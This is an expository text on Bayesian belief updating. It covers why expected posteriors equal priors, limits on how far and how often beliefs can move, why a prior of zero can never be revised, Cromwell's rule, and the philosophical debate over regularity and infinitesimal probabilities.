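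In their forecasting lecture *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt use the property to rule out some series of forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Friday at 80 percent every Monday and at 20 percent every Tuesday. It cannot rain on both 80 percent and 20 percent of Fridays, so the forecasts for at least one of the two days are wrong on average. A forecaster who says 50 percent every Monday, then 60 percent on half of the Tuesdays and 40 percent on the rest, could be right on both days.

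### Conservation of expected evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, gave the one-step property a name of its own in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). If an observation would raise an agent's belief, its absence must lower it, and the two changes must balance once each is multiplied by its probability. In the running example,

0.32 × 0.30 = 0.68 × 0.141 = 0.096.

The rarer result must therefore change the belief more. An agent that is fairly sure what it will see can gain only a little confidence from seeing it, but would lose much more from seeing something else.

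Metodiev and colleagues give an example with larger differences. An analyst considers two hypotheses about a process that produces successes and failures. The first is that the chance of success is exactly 1/2, and the second is that it could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The analyst starts with equal confidence in both and then sees five successes in a row, which raises the probability of the second hypothesis to 16/19, or about 0.84. Another success has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise the analyst's confidence in the second hypothesis by 0.06. A failure has a probability of about 0.20 and would lower that confidence by 0.24.

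Yudkowsky's main illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 anonymously published *Cautio Criminalis*, an attack on the trials. Spee described how prosecutors treated a bad life as proof that the accused woman was guilty, but also treated a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. They took fear in prison as a sign of a guilty conscience and calm as a sign of the boldness typical of witches.

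Suppose a judge thinks the probability that a woman is guilty of witchcraft is 1/5. He would raise it to 1/2 if he learned that she had led a bad life, and also if he learned that she had led a good one. His expected posterior is then 1/2, although his prior is 1/5. Either his prior should have been 1/2, or her way of life is no evidence and he should stay at 1/5. If he treats a good life as evidence of guilt because witches are especially careful to seem virtuous, he must treat a bad life as evidence of innocence.

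Anyone who followed a single trial would hear only half of this reasoning, and that half might sound plausible. The contradiction appears only when someone asks what the judge would have concluded from the opposite fact. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

Confessions had a related defect. In *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, a translated excerpt from his book, Spee argues that torture would eventually force almost any woman to confess, and that the courts burned those who held out for being obstinate. If guilty and innocent women confess equally often, a confession has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the judge's belief.

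The alternative to seeing a piece of evidence may be seeing nothing, rather than seeing evidence for the opposite, as *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) points out. Suppose there is an even chance that a colleague has run a trial, and he would mention it only if the result were favourable. The doctor hears good news with probability 0.16, which raises her belief from 1/5 to 1/2. With probability 0.84 she hears nothing, and her belief should fall to 1/7. His silence is weak evidence against the drug because it has several possible explanations, but it cannot be neutral if a report would have been good news.

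Nobody can therefore design an experiment that will, on average and by their own probabilities, make them more confident. A drug company that believes in its product can choose trials that will probably go well, but the more probable a good result is, the less it will raise the company's confidence and the more a bad result will lower it.

### The beta(2,2) puzzle

The property also applies to a whole distribution of beliefs, though this case is easy to get wrong. The blog post *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* poses a puzzle about an unknown chance of success b with a beta(2,2) prior, which is symmetric and peaks at 1/2. Someone plans to collect two observations, and the puzzle is to find the expected posterior distribution.

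Many people answer beta(3,3) because two observations bring, on average, one success and one failure, and each adds one to its parameter. The post reports that most of the author's fellow Bayesians got the question wrong. It was about the average of the posteriors, but they found the posterior for the average result.

| Successes | Probability | Posterior | Height at b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/10 | beta(2,4) | 20b(1 − b)³ |
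| 1 | 4/10 | beta(3,3) | 30b²(1 − b)² |
| 2 | 3/10 | beta(4,2) | 20b³(1 − b) |

Multiplying each height by its probability and adding gives

6b(1 − b) × [(1 − b)² + 2b(1 − b) + b²].

The bracket equals ((1 − b) + b)², which is 1, so the weighted average is 6b(1 − b), the density of the beta(2,2) prior. With a hundred planned observations, there would be 101 possible posteriors, and their weighted average would still be beta(2,2).

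It can seem odd that the posteriors average back to the prior, because every possible posterior is narrower than the prior. Their average is as wide as the prior because the three posteriors have different centres, at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The post prefers the word "average" to "expected" because an expected posterior need not resemble any posterior that could occur, just as no doctor in the running example can hold a belief of 1/5 after a single trial.

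### What a martingale can still do

An agent can sometimes predict which way her belief will probably move. The doctor, for example, knows before her trial that her belief will fall with probability 0.68. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the example of a universal law that an agent already thinks is probably true. Each observation that fits the law raises the agent's confidence slightly, while a single counterexample would eliminate it.

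For example, suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to the claim that every ball in an urn is white, and thinks that otherwise half of them are black. The next ball will be white with probability 0.95, which would raise the belief to about 0.947, or black with probability 0.05, which would lower it to zero. The agent is 95 percent sure that its belief is about to rise, but has no reason to raise it now, because the small chance of a large drop cancels the likely small gain. A rise and a fall are equally likely only in special cases, such as a belief of 1/2 and a signal that is equally accurate in both states.

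Given only its own information, the agent cannot expect its belief to rise or fall on average. An outsider who knows that the drug works, however, does expect the doctor's belief to rise. Philosophers have debated whether a rational person's present belief must always match their expected future belief, a norm called the reflection principle.

A martingale is not necessarily a random walk, whose steps are independent draws from the same distribution. A belief cannot follow a random walk for long, because it would eventually pass 0 or 1. In the running example, a favourable result adds 0.30 to a belief of 1/5 or 1/2, but only 0.14 to a belief of 4/5 and still less after that. The probability of an upward step also changes, from 0.32 at the start to 0.5 after one favourable result.

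Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. If three weeks remain and each brings an even chance of a gaffe, the probability that he wins is 1/8. Each week without a gaffe doubles that probability, to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1, while the first gaffe reduces it to zero permanently. The expected change each week is zero, but if he wins, a chart of his chances shows a steady climb. Someone who saw only that chart might wrongly conclude that the forecaster reacted too slowly.

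Finally, the property holds for probabilities and fails for log-odds. This is easy to overlook because log-odds are the natural scale for adding up evidence. With natural logarithms, the doctor's prior log-odds are −1.39. A favourable result takes them to 0 and an unfavourable one to −2.77, so their expected value is

0.32 × 0 + 0.68 × (−2.77) = −1.89.

The two possible steps are the same size, and the downward one is more likely. For any prior p and a signal of accuracy a in both states, the expected change is

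(2p − 1) × (2a − 1) × log[a/(1 − a)].

The expected change in log-odds is negative for a prior below 1/2, zero at 1/2 and positive above it, unless the signal is pure noise. Log-odds therefore move away from zero on average. In the example, the expected odds rise from 0.25 to 0.36, while the expected log-odds fall and the expected probability stays the same. Beliefs stay the same on average only when measured as probabilities. If a forecaster's recorded log-odds drift, that does not mean there is an error in the updating.

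### How far beliefs move

A belief that follows Bayes' rule can move a long way, but only by becoming more certain on average. Augenblick and Rabin measure uncertainty by q(1 − q). It is greatest at q = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, and it is zero at 0 and 1. They measure movement by the squared change in belief, (q′ − q)². Expanding the brackets gives the identity

(q′ − q)² − [q(1 − q) − q′(1 − q′)] = (2q − 1) × (q − q′).

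The agent knows the factor 2q − 1 before the signal arrives, and the expected value of q − q′ is zero, so the right-hand side averages to zero. The expected squared movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

In the running example, one trial lowers the doctor's uncertainty from 0.16 to an average of 0.118, a fall of 0.042. The squared movements are 0.090 after good news and 0.020 after bad news, and their average, weighted by 0.32 and 0.68, is also 0.042.

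Adding up the steps extends the result to a whole sequence. If the agent eventually learns the truth, the final uncertainty is zero, and the expected total movement is p(1 − p), no matter how the information arrives. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin in turn and tracks the probability that both land heads.

| Tosses | Beliefs | Total squared movement |
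|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

Each sequence has probability 1/4, so the mean is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4. If the person instead saw both coins at once, the belief would jump to 1 with probability 1/4, a squared movement of 9/16, or drop to 0 with probability 3/4, a squared movement of 1/16. The mean is again 3/16.

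This result depends on squaring the distances. Without squaring, the mean total distance is 1/2 when the tosses come one at a time and 3/8 when they come together. Splitting the information into enough small pieces can make the total distance arbitrarily large.

According to Augenblick and Rabin, the game theorists Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir recorded the result for total movement in a 1977 footnote. Augenblick and Rabin turned it into a test of whether someone's beliefs move too much. Total squared movement is never negative and has a mean of p(1 − p), so the probability that it reaches twenty times that mean is at most 5 percent. For a prior of 1/2, that threshold is 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower it to 2.69 by also bounding the variance, and to about 2.07 with a more complicated proof.

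A single sequence of beliefs is never suspicious for moving too little. Suppose the politician starts with an even chance of winning and faces a tiny risk of a gaffe on each of many days. In half of these campaigns he avoids a gaffe, and his probability of winning rises from 1/2 to 1 in steps so small that their squares add up to almost zero. The other campaigns end in one large drop, which keeps the mean sum of squared changes at 1/4.

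Similarly, for estimates of quantities, the mean squared movement of the estimate equals the average fall in variance. In the beta(2,2) puzzle, the prior variance is 1/20 and the posterior variance averages 1/30, a fall of 1/60. The estimate of b starts at 1/2 and moves by 1/6 with probability 6/10, so the mean squared movement is 6/10 × 1/36, which is also 1/60. For a yes-or-no state, the belief determines the variance, but for a quantity, one can't tell from a record of someone's estimates whether they moved too much without also knowing how uncertain the person was. As Augenblick and Rabin point out, swings between 0.01 and 0.99 would be rare for a probability but could be routine for a quantity that ranges from −1,000 to 1,000.

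### The chance of ever reaching a given belief

The martingale property also limits how often evidence can make an unlikely claim look convincing. If a belief starts at p, the chance that it ever reaches some higher level x is at most p/x.

To see why, let the agent stop watching as soon as its belief reaches x, or after some fixed number of signals if it has not. Stopping does not change the average, because each update before that point has mean zero and there are none afterward. The final belief therefore still averages p. It is at least x in the cases where the agent reached x, and at least zero in the others, so

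p ≥ x × P(the belief reaches x).

Dividing by x gives the bound. It does not depend on the number of signals, so it holds however long the agent continues. A doctor who starts at 1/5 has at most a one-in-four chance of ever holding a belief of 4/5, no matter how many trials she runs.

In the running example, the chance is exactly one in four. A belief of 4/5 requires two more favourable results than unfavourable ones. If the drug works, this lead is certain to occur sooner or later. If the drug is useless, a standard calculation for random walks puts the chance at (1/4)² = 1/16. Overall, the probability is

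1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 1/16 = 0.25.

The bound is exact because the belief either lands on 4/5 without jumping past it or falls towards zero. A target of 0.7 would give a bound of 0.29, but the true chance of reaching or passing it would still be 0.25, since no combination of results produces a belief between 1/2 and 4/5.

This also means that a company gains nothing by choosing when to stop testing, even if it continues until the results look good, provided that everyone sees every result. For a quarter of all drugs tested this way, the belief that the drug works would reach 4/5. These would include one in sixteen of the useless drugs, but four-fifths of the drugs that reached 4/5 would work, as the belief implies.

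Applying the same bound to the probability that the state is false shows that a belief starting at p has a chance of at most (1 − p)/(1 − y) of ever falling to a lower level y. Someone who is 95 percent sure of a claim should therefore think there is at least a 90 percent chance that their belief will never fall to 50 percent.

Applying the two bounds in turn limits how often a belief can swing back and forth. The chance of ever reaching 0.8 from 0.2 or below is at most 1/4, as is the chance of ever returning to 0.2 from 0.8 or above. Denain and Steinhardt conclude that ten or more such crossings have a probability of at most (1/4)¹⁰, less than one in a million. For large swings, this limit is much stricter than the one on squared movement. A belief that starts at 1/2 needs about fourteen crossings between 0.2 and 0.8 to reach a total squared movement of 5. The movement bound allows a total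 that large with a probability of up to 5 percent, while the crossing bound limits the probability of fourteen crossings to less than one in 250 million.

Aldous applies the same reasoning to elections in which several candidates start with low probabilities and only one can win. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 100 if a particular candidate wins, so a contract's price can serve as that candidate's probability in percent. Suppose all the prices start below 20 and move without jumps, and someone buys one contract on each candidate whose price reaches 20. If N candidates reach that price, the contracts cost 20N, and exactly one of them pays 100, because the eventual winner's price must pass 20 on the way up. If prices are a martingale, the expected gain is zero, so the expected value of N is 100/20, or 5. An open race should thus produce about five candidates who at some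 point have a one-in-five chance, and four of them will lose, so it is normal for several candidates to rise and then fade.

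## Why can no signal revive a state with prior probability zero?

A doctor with prior p has at most a p/x chance of ever reaching a belief of x. If the prior is one in a million, the chance of ever reaching 1/2 is at most two in a million. The bound is zero for every positive x when the prior is zero, so the doctor then has no chance of reaching any positive belief.

### Two proofs

Suppose a doctor is certain that the drug is useless, so that p = 0, and her trial then has a favourable result. The numerator of Bayes' rule is 0 × 4/5 = 0 and the denominator is 0 × 4/5 + 1 × 1/5 = 1/5, so her posterior is zero. In odds form, her prior odds of 0 times the likelihood ratio of 4 give posterior odds of 0. The same holds for any finite likelihood ratio, including the combined ratio of 4^1000 from a thousand favourable results.

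The second proof uses the averaging property. The posterior q is never negative, and its mean equals the prior, which is zero. If q had some chance of being positive, its mean would be positive, because no negative values could offset the positive ones. So q is zero with probability one. This proof doesn't use likelihoods, so it holds for any number of signals, however they depend on one another.

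Neither proof applies to a signal that the agent thought could not occur, because the first divides by the probability of the signal and the second leaves out signals with probability zero.

The same reasoning applies to a prior of one. The probability that the state is false is then zero and stays zero, so the belief stays at one.

Sharing results doesn't help agents whose common prior is zero, because multiplying zero odds by all the likelihood ratios still gives zero. The pooling formula is undefined in this case because it divides by the prior odds. Each doctor's private belief is zero whether the results are good or bad, so a colleague from outside the group, with a prior of 1/5, would learn nothing about the trials from hearing those beliefs.

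### More than two states

Suppose a drug can work, be useless or be harmful, and doctors give these states probabilities of 1/5, 4/5 and 0. A patient gets worse with probability 0.05 if the drug works, 0.1 if it is useless and 0.6 if it is harmful. After ten patients in a row get worse, the doctors are more than 99.9 percent sure that the drug is useless. Harm would explain the results far better, but Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among states that started with a probability above zero. If the doctors had given harm a probability of 0.001, taken from the 4/5, it would have become the most probable state after four such patients, at about 0.61.

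Christen, Capistrán and colleagues (2017), in *Posterior distribution existence and error control in Banach spaces*, prove a general version for an unknown theta that can take any number of values, even infinitely many. Let π be the prior and f(y | theta) the likelihood of the data y. The posterior probability of a set A of values is

P(A | y) = ∫_A f(y | theta) π(d theta) / ∫ f(y | theta) π(d theta).

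The numerator adds up the likelihood over A, weighting each part of A by its prior probability. If A has prior probability zero, the weights are zero and so is the numerator. The posterior therefore assigns probability zero to every event that has prior probability zero, which means it is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior.

When the signal s has positive probability, one can also say how far a belief can rise. The event "E and s" is never more probable than E, so

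P(E | s) ≤ P(E) / P(s).

A favourable trial has probability 0.32, so it can multiply the probability of anything by at most 1/0.32 = 3.125. It multiplies the probability that the drug works by 2.5. A rarer signal can multiply a small probability by much more, but zero multiplied by any number is still zero. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) uses the term "uniformly absolutely continuous" when one distribution is at most a constant multiple of another, and uses this condition to test whether a group's beliefs could have come from Bayes' rule.

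### A signal that is impossible in one state

Three other zeros are easy to confuse with a prior of zero. One is a likelihood of zero, which can reduce a positive belief to zero in a single update, as the black ball did in the urn example. The agent is then in the same position as someone whose prior was zero.

Such a zero can be a mistake. Suppose a doctor has never seen a rash in a patient whose drug worked, so she sets the likelihood of a rash with a working drug to zero. After ten favourable results, the odds that the drug works are 4^9, or 262,144 to 1. A single rash then reduces her belief that the drug works to zero. If she had instead set the chance of a rash at one in a thousand with a working drug and one in ten with a useless one, the rash would have divided the odds by 100 and left her belief above 0.999.

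Learning can also reduce a state's probability to zero. Earman points out in *Believing the Unbelievable* that an agent who conditions on an event gives probability zero to everything incompatible with it. A doctor who thought an unfavourable result 68 percent likely gives it probability zero once she conditions on a favourable one. If a clerk later admits to having mixed up the files, no update within her model can raise that probability above zero. She can avoid this by treating the report, rather than the result, as her signal and allowing some chance that the report is wrong.

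### A signal that the whole model excludes

Suppose the doctor with p = 0 sees a recovery that could only happen with a working drug. The signal is impossible in the only state she allows, so its total probability is

P(s) = 0 × P(s | theta = 1) + 1 × 0 = 0,

and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. In the odds form, she would have to multiply zero by infinity. The strongest possible evidence for the excluded state therefore leaves her with no posterior at all, rather than a posterior of zero.

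This can also happen to a doctor with an ordinary prior if her model lists only two results, favourable and unfavourable, and the laboratory reports that the tablets contained no drug. Earman stresses that people do learn facts they had given probability zero, and that the standard rule gives no guidance when this happens. Molavi's definition of a Bayesian agent avoids the problem by requiring the agent to give positive probability to every signal that occurs with positive probability.

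### A single point under a continuous prior

Earman also describes an infinitely sharp dart that can land anywhere on a line from 0 to 1. If all points are equally likely, each must have probability zero, since the probabilities of enough points would otherwise add up to more than 1. The dart must still land on one of these points, even though that point had probability zero.

Zeros of this kind do not prevent learning, because the neighbourhood of each point has positive probability. For example, if a coin's bias b has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the probability that b is exactly 0.37 is zero and stays zero after any number of tosses. But the probability that b lies between 0.36 and 0.38 starts at 0.02, rises to about 0.49 after 370 heads in 1,000 tosses, and reaches about 0.96 after 3,700 heads in 10,000.

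*How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) measures the evidence for a single point by dividing the posterior probability of a neighbourhood around it by the neighbourhood's prior probability. As the neighbourhood shrinks, this ratio approaches the posterior density at the point divided by the prior density there. For b = 0.37 after the first 1,000 tosses, this limit is about 26, although the point itself has probability zero both before and after the tosses.

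Excluding a whole interval matters much more. If the prior gives zero probability to all biases between 0.3 and 0.5 and spreads belief evenly over the rest, a long run of tosses with 37 percent heads will concentrate the posterior near 0.3, the closest fit the prior allows. Under a continuous prior, no data can support the claim that the coin is exactly fair. An agent who wants to test that claim must give b = 1/2 a positive prior probability, as the analyst in Metodiev and colleagues' example did.

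Signals can also vary continuously, and then every exact reading has probability zero. *Inverse Problems in a Bayesian Setting* (2015) points out that the textbook form of Bayes' rule doesn't cover this case, but densities usually solve the problem. For example, the earlier signal σ is a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher if the drug works. A reading very close to 0.8 is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. This ratio stays at 4 as the range around 0.8 shrinks, so the agent can use 4 as the likelihood ratio for a reading of exactly 0.8.

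The posterior after an event of probability zero can depend on what the agent measured. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, considers a random point in a square, with coordinates X and Y between 0 and 1, that is found to lie on the diagonal where X = Y. If someone measured the difference X − Y and found 0, all values of X are equally likely. If someone measured the ratio X/Y and found 1, larger values are more likely, and X exceeds 1/2 with probability 3/4. The results differ because points whose ratio is nearly 1 form a wedge that widens away from the origin, while points whose difference is nearly 0 form a strip of even width. Lindley concludes from this example, known as Borel's paradox, that one must condition on a quantity having taken a certain value, and not only on the point lying on the diagonal.

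An exact measurement can raise a point's probability from zero to one, as when someone reads off precisely where the dart landed. *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems* (2019), which covers inferring unknown quantities from their measured effects, gives measurement without noise as a case outside its version of Bayes' theorem. *The Bayesian Approach To Inverse Problems* (2013) also notes that absolute continuity, which always holds in its own setting, can fail elsewhere. The averaging proof still holds, because it guarantees a posterior of zero only with probability one, and the exact reading that raises a given point's probability also had probability zero.

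### Very small is different from zero

A doctor who gives the drug one chance in a million of working will make nearly the same bets as a doctor who gives it none. Their bets diverge only if the evidence favours the drug. Each favourable result beyond the number of unfavourable ones multiplies the odds by 4, and 4^10 is slightly more than a million, so ten such results bring the first doctor to about even odds while the second stays at zero.

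| Favourable minus unfavourable results | Prior of one in a million | Prior of one in a trillion | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.52 | 0 |

Making the prior a million times smaller requires only ten more net favourable results. If the drug works, the lead of favourable over unfavourable results grows by 0.6 per trial on average, so a lead of ten takes about 17 trials and a lead of twenty about 33. In natural logarithms, the prior log-odds are −13.8 for one in a million, −27.6 for one in a trillion, and minus infinity for a prior of zero, and each favourable result adds 1.39.

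*Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (Cook, 2008) compares a musician who identifies the composer in ten trials out of ten with a drunk who correctly predicts ten coin tosses. The data are the same, but most people would find the musician's claim more plausible from the start. Ten correct predictions are 1,024 times as likely if the drunk can foresee every toss as if he is guessing. They would raise a prior probability of one in a million to about one in a thousand, and ten more would raise it to just over 1/2. Someone who thought the feat impossible, and so started with a prior of zero, would stay at zero.

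The same arithmetic shows that a finite number of signals never creates certainty if every signal possible in one state is also possible in the other, as Mossel and Tamuz require. Each likelihood ratio is then positive and finite, and so is their product. If the prior is strictly between 0 and 1, the prior odds are also positive and finite, so the posterior odds are too, and the belief stays strictly between 0 and 1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point in log-odds, where probabilities 0 and 1 are infinitely far from any starting point between them. After a thousand favourable results in a row, the doctor would still have a doubt of about one in 10^601.

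Rounding on a computer may remove that doubt. In the usual 64-bit format, a program that stores the doctor's probability will round it to exactly 1 once favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones by about 28. After that, no number of unfavourable results can lower it. Storing the log-odds instead avoids the problem.

### Cromwell's rule

In August 1650, Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland, which had sided with Charles II, and begged its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley named Cromwell's rule after this appeal. The rule advises against giving probability zero to anything that could turn out to be true. Some writers, including Christen and colleagues, instead use the name for the theorem that a prior of zero stays zero. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) also use it this way in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior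 (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, and they include the fact that a prior of one stays one.

Lindley's best-known illustration is in his book *Making Decisions*. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes him as saying that a person who treats "cannot be true" as probability zero will never respond to any data, "which is surely absurd". He therefore advises readers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". A probability of one in a million is enough, but at zero, an army of astronauts bringing back samples of the cheese would make no difference. Someone who started at one in a million would reach even odds if two independent missions each found evidence a thousand times as likely on a cheese moon as on a rocky one.

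In his 1980 paper, Lindley proposed adding the rule to the axioms of probability, because they allow probabilities of zero. If a quantity has finitely many possible values, each must have positive probability. For a continuous quantity, he suggested requiring either that the density is never zero or that no open set, such as the interval between two numbers, has probability zero. The second requirement is less strict because it allows the beta(2,2) prior, which has zero density at b = 1 but gives every interval between 0 and 1 positive probability. After 100 successes in a row, the posterior mean of b under this prior is 0.98.

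The rule exempts statements that logic can prove or disprove, such as a claim about the millionth digit of pi, which a long enough calculation can settle. In *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000) includes this exemption in the rule by stating that A can have probability 1 given B only if A follows logically from B. Philosophers still disagree about whether it can ever be rational to assign probability zero outside logic.

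Prior probabilities of zero can be hard to notice because a model can imply them without anyone writing them down. Lindley imagines a scientist who expects a sequence of ones and zeros to behave like tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, she still gives the next digit an even chance of being 1. Her beliefs obey every axiom, but by choosing the fair-coin model she gave probability zero to every other bias. If she had started with a uniform prior over the bias, she would now put the chance of a 1 at 1/102.

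That prior also fails if the digits alternate between 0 and 1. Half of them are ones, so she again assigns probability 1/2 to the next digit being 1, although the pattern makes that digit obvious. She can't learn the pattern because she has given zero probability to any dependence between neighbouring digits. If she lets each digit depend on the one before, she can learn the alternating pattern but will mishandle a sequence that repeats 011. Lindley accepts that scientists have to work with simple models like these, but advises them to treat such a model as very probable rather than certain, so that they can abandon it if the data look wrong.

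He also thinks scientists need the rule to resolve their disagreements. Suppose one doctor gives the drug a 1/5 probability of working and another gives it 1/1000. After ten favourable results, both are at least 99.9 percent sure that it works. A third doctor who started at zero is still at zero, and no further trial of the same kind could bring her closer to the other two.

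## Should a prior ever contain a zero, and what if the excluded state occurs?

If a doctor gives a state a prior of zero, no number of trials can raise its probability, so a zero prior seems unwise. Several philosophers go further and say that rationality requires giving every possible state a positive probability, a norm known as regularity. The norm is easy to meet for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug works, but much harder to meet with infinitely many possibilities. Some critics would rather accept zeros and plan what to believe if an excluded event happens.

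### The case for regularity

In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang reviews three reasons for the norm, including these two. One is that certainty should require evidence that nobody could dispute, which people rarely have. The other is that people should stay open to evidence, and the philosopher David Lewis compared assigning a zero to "a firm resolve to never change your mind".

The third reason concerns bets, and comes from a 1955 paper by Abner Shimony. An agent's fair price for a bet is the probability the agent gives to winning, multiplied by the payoff. A doctor with p = 0 should therefore be willing to give away tickets that pay $100 if the drug works. She loses $100 on each ticket if the drug works and gains nothing if it doesn't. A doctor with a prior of one in a million would charge a hundredth of a cent per ticket, so she would gain something if the drug failed. Ordinary coherence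 rules out only sets of bets that lose money in every outcome. Rudolf Carnap used the term "strict coherence" for the stronger requirement that also rules out bets like the first doctor's, which can lose money but never make any.

Earman is not worried by this bet, since the doctor thinks the losing outcome has probability zero. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, agrees with Shimony that she should refuse it, but argues that she can do so without giving that outcome a positive prior. Buying and selling the ticket for $0 both have an expected value of zero, so she can break the tie by checking which outcomes are possible. Buying the ticket could make her money but never lose her any, and the reverse is true of selling it.

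Easwaran's reply leaves the usual betting argument for the probability axioms intact. A set of bets that loses money in every outcome still does so if each price improves by a small enough amount. With Shimony's bet, however, the doctor can win as soon as she charges any positive price.

### What counts as possible?

Regularity forbids zeros only for possible states, and Tang shows that its supporters disagree about what "possible" means. Shimony counted anything that logic does not rule out. Under that reading, it would be irrational to be certain of one's own existence, or of having an experience of blackness while having it. Tang credits the first example to Alan Hájek, who also points out that an omniscient being would be certain of many facts that logic leaves open.

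Robert Stalnaker instead counted a state as possible if the agent does not know it to be false. One could also count whatever the agent does not believe to be false. Both versions avoid these counterexamples, but Tang argues that they allow too much certainty. Someone who merely believes that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE could be certain of it without violating the belief version. Similarly, a doctor who believes the drug is useless could set p = 0, which is the kind of dogmatism regularity was supposed to prevent.

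Hájek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, rejects the norm altogether. He rebuts each defence of it and argues that it conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action. Earman adds that some zeros may be correct because they match objective chances. For example, in quantum mechanics, a particle prepared with spin up has no chance of being found with spin down along the same axis. A physicist who is certain about the preparation should presumably give "down" a probability of zero, but if she has any doubt about it, her probability should be positive.

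### Infinitely many possibilities

A real-valued probability cannot be positive at every point on a line. Among mutually exclusive states, at most ten can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Every positive number is at least 1/n for some whole number n, so all the states with positive probability fit in a single numbered list, but the points on a line are too numerous for any such list. If the states must also be equally likely, the problem arises even for infinitely many states that can be listed. In a fair lottery with one ticket for each whole number, each ticket's probability must be below 1/n for every n, so it must be zero. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) notes that no real-valued probability can treat infinitely many outcomes equally and also be regular, meaning that it gives every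 possible outcome a positive probability.

In 1980, Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The logician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that such numbers make sense. The proof, as Easwaran explains it, starts with all the true statements about real numbers in a standard logical language. It then adds a new symbol c and, for each positive real number, the requirement that c be above zero and below that number. An ordinary real number can satisfy any finite selection of these requirements, because it only has to be positive and smaller than the smallest number mentioned. By the compactness theorem of logic, some number system therefore satisfies all the requirements at once, along with the original statements. In that system, whose members are called hyperreals, c is an infinitesimal and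 the usual rules of arithmetic still hold.

Infinitesimal probabilities also avoid some divisions by zero. Suppose each point on a dartboard has the same infinitesimal probability c, and someone learns that the dart hit one of two particular points. Each point then has probability c/(2c), or 1/2, whereas a prior of zero would give 0/0.

Infinitesimal priors do not cure the stubbornness that Lewis complained about, however. If a doctor gives the drug an infinitesimal chance of working, a thousand favourable results multiply her odds by 4^1000, which is finite, so her posterior is still infinitesimal. Easwaran points out that only evidence whose own probability was infinitesimal could raise her belief to an ordinary level. A doctor who wants to learn from trials needs an ordinary positive prior, such as one in a million.

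Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals also fail for a fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let x be the probability that it lands heads every time. A second fair coin, tossed in the same way but starting one second later, should also have probability x of landing heads every time. Its tosses coincide with the first coin's tosses from the second one on, so the probability that those tosses of the first coin all land heads should also be x. For the first coin to land heads every time, its opening toss must land heads too, which has probability 1/2. Therefore x = x/2, and the only solution is zero, even among the hyperreals.

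Someone who wants x to be positive has to reject one of these equalities. According to Easwaran, Ruth Weintraub rejects the one between the two coins. If the rest of the argument holds, rejecting it means that starting the tosses a second later makes an endless run of heads twice as likely.

Similar problems arise without an endless future. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* describes a spoke drawn from the centre of a dartboard to its edge. Rotating it by one radian (about 57 degrees) gives a second spoke, rotating the second gives a third, and so on forever. No spoke lands on an earlier one, because no whole number of radians equals a whole number of full turns. If the whole set is then rotated by one radian, each spoke moves to the position of the next, which leaves the original set without its first spoke. Under a regular probability, the dart must be less likely to hit the rotated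 set, although the two sets differ only by a rotation. If probabilities must be regular, then physical chances could not come from laws that treat all directions alike, and a person who knew nothing about the board's orientation could not give both sets the same probability.

The paper also has examples in which the two sets do not overlap, because one could reply that a part should be less likely than the whole. One such example uses the spokes without their centre point, and a copy of that set rotated so that none of its spokes coincide with the originals. If non-overlapping sets that are rotations of each other are equally likely, the copy is as likely as the original. For the same reason, the copy is as likely as the original without its first spoke. Removing that spoke therefore leaves the original's probability unchanged, which regularity forbids.

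*Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020) gives the same proof with single points on a circle and determines generally when a regular probability can be invariant under a given set of symmetries. *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* (Parker 2018) defends Williamson's example and others like it against technical objections, including Colin Howson's claim that Williamson's coin sequences are not really alike.

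### Keeping the zeros

Easwaran's own objection to hyperreals is that nobody's beliefs could contain the distinctions between them. He assumes that a person's degrees of belief depend on physical facts and that real numbers can describe those facts. Hyperreal degrees of belief would then require a conversion from real numbers to particular hyperreals. But standard set theory cannot prove that one exists without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without saying how to construct them. Easwaran thinks it implausible that the relation between brains and beliefs is so complicated. He presents his assumptions about physics and the mind as plausible rather than proven, and he allows that simpler kinds of infinitesimal might escape the objection.

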